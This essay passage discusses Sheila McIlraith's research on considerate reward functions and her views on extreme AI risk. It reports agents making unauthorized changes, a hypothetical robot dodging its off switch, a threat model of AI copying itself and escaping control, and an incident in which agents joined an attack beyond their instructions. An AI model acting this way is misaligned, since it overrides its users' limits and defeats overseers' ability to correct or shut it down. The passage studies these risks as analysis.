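Lindner and colleagues also argue that a measure of impact must distinguish good changes from bad ones. If a chemical plant's controller minimizes the mass of its waste, it may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Counting the effects on other people solves this, as long as the agent knows how the poison affects them. But value functions that are accurate in every situation are hard to write, and the designer again faces the original problem of specifying everything that matters.

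This objection is the hardest to answer, and the researchers answer it only in part. The 2021 preprint suggests learning the value functions by watching people, by simulation or by crowdsourcing, but says the team had not tried this. The 2023 paper suggests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's rewards from their behavior, and notes that the agent needs only the average of the value functions. Rough knowledge can sometimes be enough. In one of the 2023 tests, the robot did not know that the person would look in only one cupboard, but the person still found the dishes because the robot had put everything back anyway. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong value functions may fail to accommodate others or actively harm them.

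Even perfect knowledge would not settle whose interests count. In another of the 2022 experiments, an agent could take a shortcut through a neighbor's garden, but the neighbor would lose 20 points. When the agent gave the neighbor's interests a weight of 1, it walked around the garden. When the weight was 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer route too. McIlraith and her coauthors note that the weights could make unfair treatment systematic as easily as fair treatment, and that someone could set them to harm people on purpose. The preprint also calls for agents to consider the climate and waterways, but a river has no goals to learn from, so people would have to decide what is good for it.

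### From grid worlds to language models

All these experiments used small grid worlds, in which the agent could see everything and the others usually waited their turn. The preprint acknowledges that these conditions are rare in real life, although a household robot that cleans while the residents are out comes close to meeting them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) similarly argues that the older impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because nobody can fully observe the open-ended environments where they work.

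No one appears to have published a test of the considerate reward on a language-model agent, but researchers have tried related ideas. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted Turner's penalty to restrain such agents. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, came closer to McIlraith's concern with agency by training a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The method protects the user's control but does not account for other people the program might affect.

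Recent tests show the need for something of this kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. When a request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, even though they had been told to ask. The test measured whether changes were authorized, not whether they did harm, so some may have been harmless. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents for unintended harm and found that leading agents completed over 95% of their tasks but did so safely in only 37%.

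Language models might supply some of the knowledge that researchers had to provide by hand in the kitchen experiments, since the models' training text includes a great deal about allergies and wet floors. The 2023 paper suggested asking them what people would believe in a given situation. But *SEAM* (2026), which tests agents on everyday hazards their instructions never mention, such as allergies and medication interactions, reports that agents know about the harm and cause it anyway. Better value functions would not be enough for those agents, which would also have to take harm to others into account when choosing what to do.

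## How does McIlraith relate near-term harms to extreme risks?

The worst outcomes in McIlraith's simulated kitchens are a fall on a wet floor and a meal of expired food, but she has also co-written a paper about the possible extinction of humanity. The paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), has 25 authors, and *Science* published its final form on 20 May 2024. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) confirms her authorship and notes that the paper came out just as governments and companies met in Seoul for an AI safety summit.

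The argument starts with the speed of AI progress. Companies were racing to build systems that could match people at most mental work. Each year, spending on training the leading models tripled, chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, the effective computing used to train the best models was growing about tenfold a year. Bengio and his co-authors saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields by the end of the 2030s.

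Some of the harms they name are familiar, such as injustice, social instability and a weaker shared sense of what is true. Others are large-scale crime and terrorism, automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. The gravest is an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which they think could end in human extinction.

Such a system would first need a harmful goal. Someone could give it one on purpose, but well-meaning developers could also do so by accident, because the reward used in training usually fails to capture everything they intended. McIlraith studies this problem herself, although none of the paper's 95 references lists her as an author. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system may pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar one.

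A capable system with a harmful goal could win people's trust, gather money, copy itself across servers and plant weaknesses in the software it helps to write. But it might not need to do any of this. If AI systems work faster and more cheaply than people, companies and armies that pay for human checks will lose to competitors that don't, and people will hand over control voluntarily.

McIlraith and her co-authors estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The 2023 draft already included that figure, according to the University of Toronto's *Sheila McIlraith co-authors consensus paper on AI risks and governance*. The research this would fund includes reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations that AI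 affects, as well as preventing extinction.

The paper also asks companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if their systems turn out to have specific dangerous capabilities. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable, so regulators would not have to prove that a system is dangerous. Governments would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and give outside auditors full access from the start of development. They would also hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would need to be ready to license or halt development. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on a policy.

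### What she has signed and what she has said

McIlraith had taken a public position on extinction a year earlier. On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement signed by prominent scientists and company leaders (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The *Statement on AI Risk* reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. An archived copy of the center's page from the next day lists McIlraith as a signatory. The statement gives no probability, date or cause, so her signature shows that she took the risk seriously, but not how likely she thought extinction was or how she thought it would happen.

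Her most extensive remarks in her own voice come from a public panel at the University of Toronto. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Technophilosophy September Soiree* gives the date as 10 September 2024. The philosopher Karina Vold moderated, and the other speakers were Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the university, and Sedef Kocak of the Vector Institute.

According to *The Intersection of Innovation and Ethics* (Fuentes Peralta, 2024), McIlraith defined AI safety as "the theory and practice of deploying AI systems that will not harm humanity". She then said that she personally had "a higher bar" (University of Toronto, *U of T experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics*). She said AI should help people to flourish, which for her meant living with dignity and purpose and being valued contributors to society. The two accounts word this passage differently, so at least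 one of them probably does not quote her verbatim.

The dangers she described that evening were near-term. She said AI would produce "amazing content" but also "a lot of junk and misinformation", and she predicted that companies that check facts would find a good market. She was hopeful about medicine, where AI can already predict the shapes of proteins. She also said society had to think about "how we want the world to be".

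Other panelists made the more alarming remarks. Grosse said that within five years there could be very powerful systems that would be "hard to control", and that "Trust us" was not a sufficient argument from developers. Vold brought up King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. Her example was the panel's closest link to McIlraith's research on objectives.

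The University of Toronto's *Technophilosophy September Soiree* was advertised with the question of whether the existential risks of AI are exaggerated or justified. McIlraith's closest thing to an answer is in *Techophilosophy* (2024), an attendee's article for a university AI newsletter. It reports her view that the media often tell one side of the story, and adds that the existential risks people voice do not always match what expert technologists think. The article paraphrases her, and it isn't clear which opinions are hers and which are the writer's.

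I would be a mistake to read it as a dismissal of extreme risk.

She had co-written the *Science* paper months before, and a 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list shows that Grosse and Vold had signed the extinction statement too. Believing that a risk deserves priority is compatible with finding the press coverage lopsided.

Since then she has said little in public about the largest risks. Absolutely Interdisciplinary's *Schedule* lists her as moderator of a keynote at the Toronto conference on 29 May 2025, in which her colleague David Duvenaud discussed how people could gradually lose influence to AI, but a moderator need not agree with the speaker. In the abstract of her July 2026 keynote, McIlraith mentions "significant risks and challenges", low public trust, and the tension between adopting AI carefully and seizing its benefits quickly. Her undated abstract, *AI by the People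 for the People*, is about making AI interpretable, accountable and aligned with human values. Neither abstract mentions extinction or loss of control. Her own closest references to such risks are the coffee robot that kills everyone in the queue, from her 2023 talk, and the "catastrophic outcomes" in her seminar abstract.

### One cause for small and large harms?

Both of those examples involve an incomplete objective, and the *Science* paper holds that present and future harms often share mechanisms. The muddy robot shows how an incomplete objective could lead to worse harm. After one step onto the rug, the robot can expect 7 more points. If the owner sees the mud and reaches for the off switch, the robot would get 0 by being switched off, but 5 if it could dodge the owner by taking two extra steps. A robot that has learned what the switch does will therefore dodge, even though nobody gave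 it an instinct for survival, because being off would interfere with almost any objective that takes time to achieve.

A household robot that dodges its owner is a nuisance, but a system that can break into computers, move money and persuade people has many more ways to avoid being stopped, and it can damage many more of the things its objective leaves out. On this argument, a minor harm such as a stained rug can have the same cause as a catastrophe, and the severity depends on what the agent can do.

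This is plausible, but the same remedy may not work at both scales. The considerate agent needs to know what other people value, and a more capable agent may be better at finding situations where its information about those values is wrong. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that more capable systems can better exploit weaknesses in oversight and testing. The unfamiliar situations they discuss pose another difficulty, because a system could learn the wrong goal from limited training data even if its designers had written down everything they cared about.

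The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't fit neatly either. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack, although their instructions allowed only one specified way of attacking a different target. Many of the agents recognized that they were out of bounds. A missing instruction can't explain that. The rewards used in training may have had gaps, but METR did not investigate that possibility.

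The explanation doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because a system that produces the convincing lies a fraudster asked for has done what was specified. Much of the misinformation that McIlraith worried about on the Toronto panel is deliberate misuse. Her newer research could make a misused system more effective. Schmidt Sciences' *Sheila McIlraith* describes her 2025 fellowship project, which aims to build AI that can work out what others believe and intend, and that has an incentive to consider their welfare and agency. Someone who wanted to manipulate people could remove that incentive and still use the system's ability to understand them.

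Gradual loss of influence is a harder case. Duvenaud's abstract describes a decline without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labor and thought, people lose both the control they exercise through votes and purchases and the influence they have because institutions depend on their participation. Losses in the economy, culture and politics can reinforce one another until they are effectively irreversible, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

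This fits the idea of an incomplete objective only loosely, in that markets reward profit and leave out human influence. No designer can rewrite a market's reward function, so the remedies would have to come from law and politics, and better specifications for individual agents would do little to help.

### The dispute over priorities

Some people object that talk of extinction is harmful because it takes attention from problems that already exist. In 2023, The Logic's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* reported this view among Canadian AI executives. Janssen, of the AI company AltaML, said the focus on existential risk deflected attention from finding solutions, and the head of Cohere, another AI company, gave a similar warning. Both had a commercial interest in less alarming news coverage, but they could still be right.

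Researchers have the same dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle between AI ethics and AI safety over public attention, preparedness and funding. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. But both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

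Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working together on these shared problems without hiding the disagreements, and they name IASEAI as an existing effort to bring the two sides together. They also warn that groups can attend the same conference but stay in parallel tracks and fail to engage with each other's arguments. The Paris program brought people from both fields to one building, but that alone doesn't show that they changed each other's minds.

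Their comparison shows that the two fields share problems, but it can't show whether funding one takes money from the other. Recent history might offer a test. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed in March that public talk of extinction had faded as people began to use AI for work and school. If that talk had been drawing attention and funding away from present harms, work on discrimination and misinformation should have gained both when the talk faded.

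McIlraith and her co-authors write in a *Science* paper that addressing near-term harms and extreme risks "is not a question of either/or." They expect investment in governance and safety to help with both. Some of their proposals plainly would, since incident reports and legal liability are as useful against a discriminatory system as against one that is escaping control.

Other proposals would help much less with present harms. The paper calls for the most urgent scrutiny to fall on the few most powerful systems, and for regulators to spare small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy. Those priorities make sense if the main worry is loss of control, but a program that unfairly rejects job applicants can be small, cheap and entirely predictable, and a regulator that spent most of its effort on the largest models could easily miss it.
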